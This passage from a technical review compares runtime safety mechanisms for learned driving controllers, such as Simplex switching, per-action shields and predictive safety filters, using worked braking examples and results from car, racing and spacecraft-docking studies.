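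Ramakrishna and colleagues report that, compared with the network alone, the car left the track 60% less often with the learned weights and 40% less often with fixed weights, so most of the improvement didn't depend on learning the weights. The car reached about 0.40 m/s with the learned weights, while the two controllers on their own averaged between 0.29 and 0.39 m/s.

The paper doesn't compare blending with an ordinary hard switch. It lists the weights a hard switch would use, which give the network full control on straights and near bends and the other controller full control in bends. But it doesn't report how many times the car left the track or how fast it drove with those weights. The experiment therefore shows that two imperfect controllers together can do better than one, but not that blending is better than switching.

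Even the comparison with the network alone has a weakness. The network and the lane-following controller each drove ten laps at a fixed speed, but the blended versions changed speed as they drove, and the researchers grouped those versions' track exits by speed afterwards. The learned weights reduced exits at 0.65 m/s to three, but the car may have spent little time at that speed and so had few chances to leave the track. The fixed-weight version also slowed down whenever the controllers disagreed, which may have prevented some exits regardless of how the car was steered.

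Blending also took more computing time. A control cycle lasted about 130 ms with learned weights, compared with 80 ms for either controller alone, so at 0.4 m/s the car travelled 5.2 cm between commands instead of 3.2 cm. We can learn little about comfort from the experiment, because at 0.4 m/s, turning the wheels of such a small car from straight ahead to 30 degrees adds only about 0.3 m/s² of sideways acceleration.

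### Two safe commands can make an unsafe one

Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of the road, with room to pass on both sides. The learned driver steers left and the baseline controller steers right, equally sharply. Either command avoids the obstacle, but an equal mixture sends the car straight into it. Jäger and colleagues cite such cancellation as one reason blended controllers are hard to prove safe. Another reason is that the mixture can settle into a state that neither controller targets. Behind a slower car, the learned driver might speed up to close the gap while the baseline controller slows down to widen it, and the blended car would then follow at whatever distance made the two commands cancel out.

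Straight-line braking avoids the cancellation problem if the baseline controller's weight can rise far enough. In the braking example, the learned driver proposes +2 m/s² and the baseline controller −6 m/s². With the DeepNNCar's weights for bends, 0.8 for the learned driver and 0.2 for the baseline controller, the result is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = +0.4 m/s², and the car accelerates into the obstacle. The baseline controller needs a weight of at least 0.75 for the car to brake at the required 4 m/s².

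An engineer could raise the baseline controller's weight from 0 to 1 as the spare distance falls from 10 m to zero. The car would then start to slow at a gap of 60 m, settle at 4 m/s² of braking and never use up all its spare distance. But its acceleration would initially change at 24 m/s³, which is hardly gentler than a switch. Spreading the transition over 40 m of spare distance reduces this to 6 m/s³, but the baseline controller then intervenes from a gap of 90 m. Jäger and colleagues warn more generally that, to be provably safe everywhere, a blend may have to bring in the baseline controller before it is needed.

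On the DeepNNCar, the weights were also learned, so the safety mechanism contained another unverified part. When the car met states it had not explored in training, it sometimes chose the wrong weights and left the track. Ramakrishna and colleagues solved this with more training on their small tracks, but a public road has far more states to explore. They consider the method suitable only for soft constraints, limits the system can occasionally violate without serious harm, such as the edge of an indoor track. They leave hard constraints, which would include not hitting a pedestrian, to future work.

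### A fail-safe trajectory kept ready

Much of the trouble comes from using a baseline controller designed long before the car reached its current situation. The alternative is to plan the emergency manoeuvre while driving and keep it ready. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to urban traffic, and *Fail-Safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff, 2021) develops a way to compute the manoeuvres.

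*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes how a planner keeps the manoeuvre available. As with the predictive safety filter, the car falls back on its last safe plan when the software finds no new one. Here that plan is a fail-safe trajectory, a verified path and speed that bring the car to a safe state. The planner accepts a preferred trajectory only if another fail-safe trajectory will be available at the next planning step. Otherwise, it modifies the preferred trajectory and tries again.

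This helps with the handover because the emergency manoeuvre begins where the last verified plan expected the car to be, so the planner has the speed, the bend and the steering angle in advance. In the bend on the poor road, it could plan to brake at 2.6 m/s² first and then harder as the car slows, so the tyres don't slide. It could also limit the jerk, and the verification would then cover the extra distance this takes.

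A comfortable stop takes longer, however, and the software has to predict traffic until the car stops. From 20 m/s, the car needs 3.3 s to stop at 6 m/s², 5 s at 4 m/s² and 10 s at 2 m/s². In those times, a pedestrian who may walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s could get as far as 6.7 m, 10 m or 20 m from the starting point. Planning a gentler stop therefore means the software has to treat more of the road as occupied and rejects the preferred trajectory more often. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* uses 4 m/s² as a compromise.

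Researchers have built this mechanism into several kinds of driving software. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek, Koschi and Althoff) describes a version designed to fit into existing motion planners. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each component responsible for a driving behaviour must supply a planned trajectory and a fail-safe one, and a verifier checks whether the fail-safe one avoids every place other road users could occupy. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a large language model to make driving decisions and computes, in parallel, fail-safe solutions that end in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely.

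Pek and colleagues tested their 2020 version on critical urban scenarios recorded in real traffic. The car executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner that was unaware of other road users. This was a demanding test of safety, because the verification must have had to reject many of that planner's proposals. Recorded traffic cannot react, however, so the test could not show how drivers behind would respond to a fail-safe stop.

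### One large correction or many small ones

Each correction by a shield is usually smaller than the change made by a switch, but the shield may have to keep correcting for longer. Hobbs and colleagues suggest several measures of how much a mechanism interferes, including the time it spends intervening, the size of the change in the command, and the total difference between proposed and actual commands over time.

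In the earlier example at 51 m, where the car had been holding 20 m/s, Simplex brakes at 6 m/s² until the car stops, while the shield brakes at 2 m/s² for one period and then limits the command to −4 m/s². If the learned driver continues to propose +2 m/s², or gives in after the first correction and proposes −4 m/s² itself, the results are as follows:

| | Simplex switch | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sudden change in acceleration | 6 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
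| Time spent intervening if the driver persists | 3.3 s | 5 s |
| Total correction if the driver persists | 27 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Total correction if the driver gives in | 7 m/s | 0.4 m/s |

The shield causes a smaller jolt than Simplex switching, whether the learned driver responds sensibly to the first correction or persists. Its total correction, which is the difference between the proposed and actual acceleration added up over time, is far smaller if the driver responds sensibly but slightly larger if the driver persists.

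Some shields are more abrupt. When the barrier-function shield first reduces an acceleration of +2 m/s² at 20 m/s, the jerk is about 7 m/s³ with *γ* = 1. Setting *γ* = 10 makes the shield act later and raises the commanded jerk to about 60 m/s³. That is more than the brakes in the handover example could deliver, so the jolt is much the same as that of a switch.

Repeated corrections can also distort the learned driver's memory. If the driver adds up past errors, as the speed controller did, the total grows while the car stays below its target speed, and the driver may propose ever stronger acceleration. The shield still blocks these proposals, but when the obstacle moves away, the learned driver may accelerate much harder than necessary. Sending the learned driver the command the car actually received, so that it can adjust its memory, would reduce this effect.

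## What have driving tests of switching found?

A collision count alone is not enough to judge a switching design. If the baseline controller drives 95% of the time, a test without collisions mostly shows that the baseline controller is safe, and the car gains little from having a learned driver. Researchers also need to measure how long each controller drove and how much speed the car lost. They need runs with the learned driver alone, or they can't tell how many collisions the switch prevented. If a simulator uses the same equations as the safety proof, a simulated test can expose a programming error but not an error in the equations.

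*SL1-Simplex*, from 2020, regulates a vehicle's speed on changing road surfaces. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles*, presented Simplex-Drive, a design for changing lanes in traffic. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, tried four learned drivers on the one-tenth-scale racing car with the reachability monitor. More recently, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, developed a way to enlarge the recoverable set while the car drives. The set-ups compare as follows:

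| Design | Vehicle | Learned driver | Baseline controller | Reason to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SL1-Simplex* | AutoRally research vehicle | Any high-performance controller | Adaptive speed controller | Vehicle leaves its safety envelope, or its model is too inaccurate |
| Chen and colleagues | Simulated car in dense traffic | Network trained by reinforcement learning | Velocity obstacles | A safety condition fails |
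| Musau and colleagues | Small racing car, simulated and real | Two trained by imitation, two by reinforcement learning | Steering towards the widest gap, unverified | The car could hit something within a second |
| Maderbacher and colleagues | Racing car on a track | Any controller | Simple controller, verified by reachability analysis | The command could take the car out of the recoverable set |

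### Velocity obstacles in dense traffic

The baseline controller in Simplex-Drive uses velocity obstacles, a method from robotics for avoiding moving objects. The velocity obstacle of another car is the set of velocities at which the controlled car would hit it if both cars kept their speed and direction. The controller computes this set for every nearby car and chooses a velocity outside all of these sets.

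Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s, 40 m behind another that travels at 12 m/s in the same lane. If each car is represented by a circle of 1.5 m radius, they collide when their centres come within 3 m. Seen from the slower car, the faster one approaches at 8 m/s, and the directions of approach that end in a collision form a cone with a half-angle of arcsin(3/40) ≈ 4.3 degrees. The faster car can leave the cone by slowing to 12 m/s or by moving sideways at 0.6 m/s or more, which takes it at least 3 m to the side in the five seconds before it draws level. A car in the next lane has its own cone, which may rule out the sideways movement. In dense traffic the cones can cover most of the available velocities, and slowing down may be the only option left.

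The calculation assumes that the other cars don't change speed or direction. If two cars are both travelling at 12 m/s, the one behind is outside the cone at any distance, even 5 m, because the gap isn't closing. If the front car then brakes at 6 m/s² and the one behind manages only 4 m/s², the front car stops in 12 m and the rear car needs 18 m, so with a 5 m gap they collide. A safety proof based on velocity obstacles therefore has to include a limit on how hard other cars can brake or turn, and a following distance that allows for it.

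Chen and colleagues formally prove that their design, Simplex-Drive, is correct, and its switching component is also verified. They report that in simulated lane changes it always kept the car safe without sacrificing performance, even where the network's own decisions would have led the car out of the safe states. A real driver who cuts in or brakes unexpectedly hard might violate the proof's assumptions, and a simulation whose drivers follow those assumptions would not show whether the car stays safe in such cases.

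### A racing car among cones

Musau and colleagues used four learned drivers, which only steered while a separate program held the speed constant. Two of them learned to imitate a program that kept the car in the middle of an empty track. One of these was DAVE-2, a network that calculates a steering angle from camera images and had originally driven a full-size Lincoln. The other was a much smaller network that used nine distances from a laser scanner. The remaining two drivers learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for progress around the track. One was a network the same size as the small imitation network, trained with the Soft Actor-Critic algorithm, and the other multiplied 271 laser distances by a set of weights.

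After a switch, a learned driver regained control only when its proposals had passed the monitor's test for 25 control periods, or 1.25 s. This rule combines a dwell time with a check of the learned driver's current behaviour. It also magnifies the effect of false alarms. If one rejection restarts the count, the learned driver has control only when its last 25 proposals have all passed. With a monitor that rejected one proposal in 20 at random, it would have control about 28% of the time.

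The researchers ran 1,440 simulations of up to 60 s each, at three speeds and with or without six randomly placed traffic cones. None of the learned drivers had been trained with cones. The car crashed in 93 simulations (6.5%). The monitor was active throughout, so this figure doesn't show how many crashes it prevented.

Of the 93 crashes, 53 happened at 1.5 m/s with a driver trained by imitation. If the researchers spread the runs evenly over drivers and speeds, 22% of those runs ended in a crash, compared with about 3% of the others. The monitor's one-second horizon suited the real car, but the simulator modelled friction differently, so the car needed more warning in simulation. When Musau and colleagues lengthened the horizon in later runs, those crashes no longer occurred.

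The test could reveal this problem because the simulator calculated the car's motion with its own physics, while the monitor used a simple model with parameters fitted to measured driving. The longer horizon removed the observed crashes but gave no guarantee, because the baseline controller was unverified.

### How much of the driving was left to the learned drivers?

The monitor interfered far more at higher speeds. The table gives the learned driver's share of the driving time, in simulation with cones and on a real track without any:

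| Learned driver | Simulated, 0.5 m/s | Simulated, 1.0 m/s | Simulated, 1.5 m/s | Real, 0.5 and 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network (DAVE-2) | 78% | 54% | 38% | 9–12% |
| Laser network, imitation | 83% | 61% | 33% | 14–24% |
| Laser network, reinforcement | 43% | 13% | 9% | 10–26% |
| Weighted laser distances | 67% | 46% | 27% | 16–24% |

The cones caused only some of these interventions. Even on the empty simulated track at 1.0 m/s, the speed assumed in training, the network trained by reinforcement learning had control only 11% of the time. Training had rewarded the network for fast laps, and it took bends aggressively.

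Part of the speed effect follows from the monitor's assumption that the steering stays fixed for a whole second. In the model fitted to the car, turning the wheels fully gives a turning radius of 0.67 m. Holding that command for a second from a straight course would move the car sideways by 0.18 m at 0.5 m/s, 0.62 m at 1.0 m/s and 1.09 m at 1.5 m/s. The simulated track is 2 m wide at its narrowest point, so a driver in the middle could briefly steer that hard at 1.0 m/s without causing an alarm, but at 1.5 m/s the predicted path would reach the wall. Most of the real track was less than 1 m wide, so the same command would cause an alarm there at 1.0 m/s too.

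A monitor that predicted the learned driver's later steering commands would avoid many of these alarms. Musau and colleagues want to build one, but predicting the camera network's commands would require generating future images, which is also a problem for Phan and colleagues' return rule.

The real car had no collisions in 80 runs, but this is limited evidence of safety. The learned drivers had control only about 17% of the time, averaged over all the settings, so the runs mainly tested the baseline controller. Even at the 3% crash rate from the easier simulations, one would expect only two or three crashes in 80 runs, and the real track had no cones to hit. The researchers attribute the learned drivers' low share of control to the nearby walls and to the drivers' difficulty coping with the real world after training in simulation.

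DAVE-2 has about 1.6 million parameters, while the vision-language-action models that some developers now train to drive from images and text often have billions. The monitor checks only the command, so a larger network wouldn't make its calculation harder. But DAVE-2 already needed so much of the car's onboard computer that the researchers moved all the learned drivers to a separate machine and left the monitor on the car. The monitor exceeded a 10 ms limit per calculation in roughly 0.5 to 1.7% of cases, and a 25 ms limit in less than 0.1%.

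The learned drivers did not choose the speed, so these shares measure how often the monitor overruled them, not how much the car slowed down. Jäger and colleagues measured speed directly and found that their delivery robot was a third slower on the square track.

### When the road surface changes

The racing car's monitor relied on a single model of how the car moves. *SL1-Simplex* addresses the case in which such a model stops being accurate because the road turns wet, snowy or icy. It controls speed, so the test of its safety is wheel slip rather than collisions. Wheel slip is the difference between the speed of the car and the speed at which the rim of the wheel turns,

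*s* = |*v* − *rw*|,

where *v* is the car's speed, *r* the wheel's radius and *w* its rate of rotation. A freely rolling wheel has no slip. A locked wheel on a car moving at 20 m/s has a slip of 20 m/s, and a car with locked front wheels can hardly steer. The baseline controller has to bring the car to the desired speed while keeping the slip within limits, which combines the work of anti-lock brakes and traction control.

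The controller stores several models of the vehicle, each made in advance for a particular surface. If none fits, it learns a new one from the most recent sensor data. Whichever model is in use, an adaptive controller continually compares the predicted motion with the measured motion and compensates for the difference. The monitor uses the same comparison, and takes control away from the learned driver if the estimated error becomes too large, even if the car is still within its safety envelope.

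The software keeps learning while the learned driver is in control. If it began only after a switch, the car could go out of control while the software was still collecting data. Even an immediate update can come too late. In the braking example, if the car is approaching the obstacle at 20 m/s and detects at a gap of 53 m that the road allows only 3 m/s² of braking, it needs 67 m to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s (33 km/h), however good its new model is. To prevent this, the car would have to detect the slippery surface before reaching it, or drive more slowly.

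*SL1-Simplex* also imposes a minimum dwell time on every controller and vehicle model, including the learned driver, to rule out infinitely many switches in a finite time. A single control period would be enough, and a longer dwell time could delay the forward switch.

Trials on the AutoRally platform reportedly confirmed that the design was effective. The first model the software learned was good enough for the rest of the drive, so the experiment didn't test replacing one learned model with another.

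The design also assumes that the sensors identify the driving environment accurately, that the road is flat, and that the left and right sides of the vehicle behave identically. Ice under only the left wheels violates the last assumption, because the right wheels then brake harder and turn the car. A model of forward motion alone does not include turning.

### Enlarging the recoverable set while driving

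Reachability analysis uses conservative estimates, and their errors add up over a long calculation. The set of states proven recoverable may therefore omit many from which the baseline controller would recover. Maderbacher and colleagues start with a small proven set and add to it when the learned driver's chosen action would take the vehicle outside it.

When a command would take the car outside the set, their program widens the predicted state into a box of similar states. It then calculates, control cycle by control cycle, where the baseline controller could take the car from anywhere in that box. If every path reaches the set without passing through an unsafe state, the program adds the box and the paths to the set. It can also add them if the paths keep returning to states the calculation has already covered. If the calculation finds a possible violation, or reaches no result within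 a fixed number of cycles, the set doesn't change.

In the braking example, suppose engineers have verified braking only from speeds up to 15 m/s, and the learned driver proposes a command that would take the car to 15.2 m/s at a gap of 80 m. The program might test all speeds from 15 to 16 m/s and gaps from 75 to 85 m. In the worst case, the car starts at 16 m/s with a gap of 75 m. It brakes to 15 m/s in a quarter of a second and covers 3.9 m, which leaves a gap of 71 m. It needs only 28 m to stop from there, so calculating three control periods ahead is enough to add this whole range of speeds and gaps to the verified set.

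If the box is too large, the program can reject safe states. Closer to the obstacle, a box with the same speeds and gaps from 30 to 40 m would fail, because a car at 16 m/s needs 32 m to stop. The program would then reject the whole box, including a car at 15.2 m/s with a gap of 35 m, although that car needs only 29 m to stop. A smaller box would succeed, but the program would have to repeat the work for more of the neighbouring states.

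If the onboard computer is too slow to finish the proof within the control period, the baseline controller takes over and the calculation continues in the background or after the drive. The learned controller may then stay in control the next time the same situation occurs. This approach suits a race track because the car meets the same corners on every lap and needs fewer new proofs over time. On public roads, the combination of bend, speed and surrounding traffic varies much more, so the benefit would probably build up more slowly.

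If the baseline controller would fail from the new state, the program tries to repair the controller with a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back into the known recoverable set. Maderbacher and colleagues illustrate this with a single quantity *x* that must stay between −3 and 8, while the learned controller tries to keep it as high as possible. In each cycle, *x* either rises by 2 or falls by 1. The initial recoverable set runs from −1 to 2. The baseline controller sends *x* back down from 4, so the program can extend the set to 4. But a gap in the baseline controller's rules lets *x* keep rising from 6 past the limit. The program finds that two "down" commands bring *x* from 6 back to 4, and adds them to the controller's rules. After one more repair, the set extends to 8, the highest value that the safety rule allows.

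Their monitor can also enforce deadlines, whereas the other designs only keep the car out of unsafe states. For example, a rule might require a car to slow to 10 m/s within three seconds of entering the pit lane. The researchers know of no earlier Simplex design that enforces such rules.

The 2025 paper applies the method to a racing car, adds a further track, and reports that the method automatically produced Simplex designs that were both verified and high-performing. The switching algorithm is unlatched and has no dwell time, so it could switch rapidly back and forth between controllers at the boundary.

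The proof holds only for a car that moves as the model predicts. The method requires linear equations of motion within each of the model's modes, and a steering car obeys them only approximately. Extra proofs at run time use the same model, so they don't correct this error. They may make it more dangerous, because a recoverable set that is too small gives the car an accidental margin against modelling errors, and each extension of the set uses up some of that margin. Such errors can be large, as Jäger and colleagues found when their real robot repeatedly broke a limit that it had never broken in simulation.

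### Safe driving that misses its destination

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, examined a failure that the other tests leave out, in which a car drives safely but fails its mission. In highway-env, a simple highway simulator, the car had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal before its budget ran out. They inserted faults into the planner's commands, such as skipping a checkpoint.

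They adapted Simplex-Drive for comparison, along with ORCA, a variant of velocity obstacles in which each vehicle does part of the avoiding. Their own monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if it would endanger either the car or the mission. A fallback controller that follows the lane and slows down then takes over for as long as the commands fail the test. Each method drove 108 times under the same conditions:

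| Method | Missions completed | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 44% | 0 |
| Adapted Simplex-Drive | 44% | 1.4 |
| ORCA | 40% | 49.6 |
| Mission monitor | 73% | 5.4 |

The margin of error is eight or nine percentage points in each row. Simplex could hardly have done better here because its monitor had no information about checkpoints or budgets and the researchers chose faults that need not endanger the car. It also did no measurable harm to the mission, which is the more informative result. ORCA intervened about 36 times as often and did not improve the result either.

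The planner in these runs followed fixed rules. In a smaller trial with 36 runs per method, a network trained by reinforcement learning gave the commands instead. It completed 28% of the missions alone, 25% with the Simplex monitor and 75% with the mission monitor. The margins of error are about 15 points, so the drop from 28% to 25% could easily be chance, but the rise to 75% is clear.

Tsai and Hariri do not compare collision rates, but their analysis of the failures suggests that the car was often in danger. Of the 30 runs in which the mission monitor failed, 24 (22% of all the monitor's runs) involved a failure of basic driving safety. In all 30, the fallback controller had taken over but could not recover, most often in dense traffic. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the fallback's limited ability to recover was a bigger problem than detecting the faults.

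A monitor based on the fallback's recoverable set would address this directly. Predicting more steps ahead is only a partial substitute. With one-step prediction, the system completed 52% of missions and the monitor intervened about 17 times per run. With four steps, the system completed 72% and the monitor intervened about five times per run. Predicting eight steps brought almost no further gain.

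## What have tests of shields found, and have the two designs been compared directly?

Researchers have compared Simplex mechanisms and per-action shields directly, but the most detailed comparisons used a simulated spacecraft, not a car. Other researchers compared ways of correcting an action on a pendulum and a small drone. Researchers have also tested shields on road vehicles, from miniature race cars to a drive-by-wire test vehicle, but mostly one shield at a time, without comparing it to others.

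### Shields on race cars

Racing is a demanding test for a shield, because a fast driver has to go close to the limits the shield enforces. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) describes a filter meant to keep miniature race cars on the track while allowing aggressive manoeuvres. The drivers were people and a neural network trained by imitation. Like the predictive filter in the braking example, this one looks for a safe plan whose first command is as close as possible to the driver's.

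How much freedom the filter leaves the driver depends on its tyre model and on the states in which its safe plans may end. The filter uses the Pacejka model, a standard formula for the force a tyre produces as it slips. A cruder model would need a larger margin in fast bends. The filter's plans can end with the car still moving, because they use a terminal set computed for bends of constant curvature. Requiring every plan to end at a standstill would make the plans long, and the computer's memory and speed limit their length.

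*Chronos and CRS* (2022), which presents a miniature car and its control software, adds a term that smooths the commands. The filter minimises

‖*u*₀ − *û*‖² + Σ‖Δ*uᵢ*‖²,

with a weight on each term, where *û* is the driver's command, *u*₀ is the command the car receives and Δ*uᵢ* is the change from one planned command to the next. This reduces jolts, but the filter may now alter commands that were safe. Suppose the braking car is holding its speed far from any obstacle, and the driver asks for +2 m/s². If the second term has a quarter of the weight of the first, the filter sends about 1.6 m/s² in the first period and 1.9 m/s² in the next.

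A more recent test used a custom vehicle with a motor in each wheel, on a large skidpad closed to traffic. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), a neural network learns the safe set from training examples chosen using a condition that optimal manoeuvres satisfy. The paper reports that choosing examples this way improves the filter and speeds up learning, and it demonstrates the filter in racing with shared control. Nobody can compute the exact safe set for this vehicle, so the researchers used a larger network, trained for longer, as the reference. Agreement between the two networks doesn't prove that either has the boundary right, so the experiment is better evidence about efficient learning than about guaranteed safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) applies the same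 type of filter to a drifting vehicle.

### Lane changes and intersections

In traffic, a shield has to predict other drivers as well as handle fixed boundaries like the edge of a race track. The safety supervisor in *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a model of how people decide to change lanes, based on the regret they might feel about their choice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) uses predictions of several other road users to restrict what a learned controller may try at an intersection. The controller learns to avoid collisions while making other cars brake as little as possible, so the test also measures disruption to surrounding traffic, which a collision count would not include.

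*Automated Lane Change Strategy using Proximal Policy Optimization-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a safety module that works both during and after training. The module is meant to reduce the chance of a catastrophic action rather than rule it out. The car can also abort a lane change at any point and return to its original lane.

A shield that accounts only for other drivers' likely behaviour can allow more actions than one that accounts for everything they could do, but its guarantee is weaker. In the earlier overtaking example, another car pulls out 10 m ahead. A shield that treats this as too unlikely to matter lets the learned driver overtake, while a worst-case shield makes it stay behind.

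*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 47 works whose methods are designed to guarantee safety during and after training. Eighteen concerned driving, and only two of those included physical experiments. In one, Kochdumper and others replaced each unsafe command with the nearest safe one, on simulated highways and on a real one-tenth-scale car.

The survey also cites two driving studies that compared one kind of shield with another. For adaptive cruise control, Brosowsky and others (2021) found that a driver learned slightly faster when the shield removed unsafe actions from its choices than when it corrected them afterwards. Wang (2022) found that a driver with a restricted list of actions reached its goal less often than one whose continuous commands were corrected, but the list had only three actions, which may explain the difference.

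Comparisons with an unprotected driver can be misleading too. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tried to replicate published results with the original code. Some studies had given only the protected learner easier starting positions or better-tuned settings. Others had made the unprotected learner carry on after a crash, so it also had to learn what to do next. Once Hamilton and colleagues accounted for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

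### Four mechanisms on one spacecraft

In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) tested four mechanisms on the same simulated task. A 12 kg spacecraft starts almost 10 km from another and flies towards it under a conventional controller that ignores the safety limits. Its speed may not exceed 0.2 m/s plus about 0.0041 m/s for each metre of distance between them, which allows 4.3 m/s at 1 km and 0.6 m/s at 100 m. A further rule limits its speed along each axis to 10 m/s.

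Two mechanisms were Simplex switches and two were optimising shields. One of each type used an explicit safe set and the other an implicit one, with a five-second simulation of a backup controller. All four kept the spacecraft safe, but they behaved differently near the limits:

| Mechanism | Behaviour near a limit | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit Simplex | Holds the spacecraft at the limit | 1.0 |
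| Explicit shield | Starts correcting earlier, never reaches the limit | 3.3 |
| Implicit Simplex | Chatters | 11.3 |
| Implicit shield | Looks identical to the explicit shield | 13.3 |

The two switches behaved differently because they had different backup controllers. The explicit switch's backup commanded just enough thrust to put the spacecraft on the limit, much as the shield in the braking example settles at −4 m/s². The implicit switch's backup steered towards a parking orbit, away from the limit, so the main controller soon regained control and pushed the spacecraft back towards the limit. The unlatched switch in the braking example chattered for the same reason.

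Computing time depended more on how the mechanism defined the safe set than on how it corrected a command. With an explicit set, the shield took over three times as long as the switch, but with an implicit set it took only 18% longer, because the simulation took up most of the time. A car might need a longer simulation, such as the 51 steps of braking from 20 m/s. The figures are relative, so they don't show whether any of the mechanisms could run within a car's control period.

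Dunlap and colleagues recommend switching where computing power is scarce or a simulation has to run faster than real time. For physical tests and operational use, they prefer the optimising shield if the computer can run it, because it interferes less with the main controller and is better at handling several limits at once.

The researchers calculated that the thrusters are strong enough to keep a spacecraft within its speed limits if it is already within them, so every allowable state is also safe. This is not true of a car, so docking was easier than driving in this respect. Hobbs and colleagues also ran all four types on their car and wall and found small differences, but that test is a textbook exercise in which the car only accelerates and brakes in a straight line.

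All four spacecraft mechanisms were also unlatched. The test therefore compared ways of choosing a replacement command, and it provides little evidence about a Simplex design that keeps control until the danger has passed. Dunlap and colleagues treat latched switches as a further layer of protection for when a fault compromises the first mechanism or an operator wants to investigate odd behaviour.

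### How often each mechanism intervened

Hamilton and colleagues tested the same four types with 880 learned controllers. They trained ten for each combination of task, mechanism, learning algorithm and training method, and ran each controller 100 times with the mechanism on and 100 times with it off. The tasks were balancing a pendulum, which used only an implicit Simplex mechanism, and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 m away and had to come within 20 m at less than 0.2 m/s.

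The researchers trained controllers with two learning algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and Soft Actor-Critic. PPO learns from actions chosen by its current version, while Soft Actor-Critic can also learn from other actions. Controllers trained with Soft Actor-Critic docked in at most 11% of runs, partly because the researchers reused rewards designed for PPO, so the docking figures below are all for PPO.

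To see what a mechanism does to a competent controller, one can look at those trained without any mechanism but with a penalty for breaking the speed limits. In two dimensions, adding each mechanism after training had these effects:

| Mechanism added | Docked without it | Docked with it | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Simplex | 68% | 67% | 1 in 763 steps |
| Implicit Simplex | 93% | 91% | 0.6 in 709 steps |
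| Explicit shield | 69% | 68% | 135 in 794 steps |
| Implicit shield | 76% | 78% | 138 in 751 steps |

None of the mechanisms noticeably changed the success rate, but the shields intervened over a hundred times as often as the switches. Without them, the controllers broke a limit in only about one step per run, so most of the shields' corrections were unnecessary. These corrections came from the *α* term, which makes a shield act before the spacecraft reaches a limit. "Minimally invasive" refers to the size of each correction, so a shield can fit that description and still intervene in a sixth of all steps.

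The implicit shield made smaller corrections than implicit Simplex. Among controllers trained with their mechanism on and a penalty for using it, the average correction was about seven times as large with implicit Simplex. The two explicit mechanisms made corrections much closer in size when they had to restrain a controller trained without penalties, probably because explicit Simplex again commanded only what the limit required.

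The second column of the table also gives a rough idea of how much chance affected the results. These controllers were all trained without a mechanism, apparently in the same way, yet their success rates when tested without one ranged from 68% to 93%. A difference of 10 or 20 points between two mechanisms may therefore be due to chance. Comparing the same controllers with the mechanism on and off is more reliable.

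In three-dimensional docking, the implicit shield intervened at almost every step, and only about 3% of runs succeeded. Controllers that docked in 80% of runs without the shield did no better than this with it. Three groups of controllers, trained in different ways, had exactly the same average success and run length, so the controllers' own commands evidently had no effect. The shield was probably faulty or far too restrictive, so this result should not count against optimising shields in general.

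### Learning to depend on the mechanism

If a learned driver trains with a shield that always brakes for it, and the reward depends only on arriving quickly and safely, the driver gets no extra reward for learning to brake. Hamilton and colleagues call a controller dependent if it needs a safety mechanism, such as a shield, to be safe and successful. They test for this by switching the mechanism off.

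These are the success rates in two-dimensional docking for controllers that trained with each mechanism, with and without a penalty for each intervention:

| Mechanism in training | No penalty, on → off | With penalty, on → off |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit Simplex | 85% → 83% | 88% → 89% |
| Implicit Simplex | 92% → 34% | 73% → 46% |
| Explicit shield | 96% → 23% | 93% → 80% |
| Implicit shield | 96% → 19% | 95% → 77% |

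Without a penalty, success collapsed for three of the four mechanisms once the researchers switched them off. Controllers from the fourth, explicit Simplex, still docked with it off, but they had become dependent on it too and broke a speed limit in about two thirds of all steps. With a penalty, they broke one about once per run, compared with about 150 times for the controllers from the other three mechanisms.

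The results varied between tasks and between controllers trained in the same way. On the pendulum, controllers trained with the mechanism and no correction of their training data did equally well when the mechanism was removed. In three dimensions, a penalty largely prevented dependence for every mechanism except the failed implicit shield. Hamilton and colleagues therefore conclude that training with a mechanism always carries a risk of dependence, and that whether a controller becomes dependent is partly a matter of chance.

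They recommend explicit Simplex for training. They explain that it intervenes only at the last moment, so the controller explores more states for itself, whereas a shield steers the controller away from the boundary earlier, which makes its experience more repetitive. However, the shields led controllers to their first successes sooner.

The penalties may also have favoured explicit Simplex. Each intervention reduced the controller's reward by 0.001, but each step above the speed limit reduced it by at least 0.1. In the final evaluation, which counted both penalties, the controllers trained with explicit Simplex and no penalty scored −22.5 on average with the mechanism on. They had about 242 interventions per run, so they lost close to 0.1 per intervention, and only speeding penalties could add up to that much. The mechanism therefore seems to have held the spacecraft marginally above the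 limit. In training with penalties, a controller that relied on it would then have lost about a hundred times as much reward as one that relied on a shield that intervened before the limit. A larger penalty for interventions might have made the controllers trained with shields just as independent, but the researchers left the effect of its size to future work.

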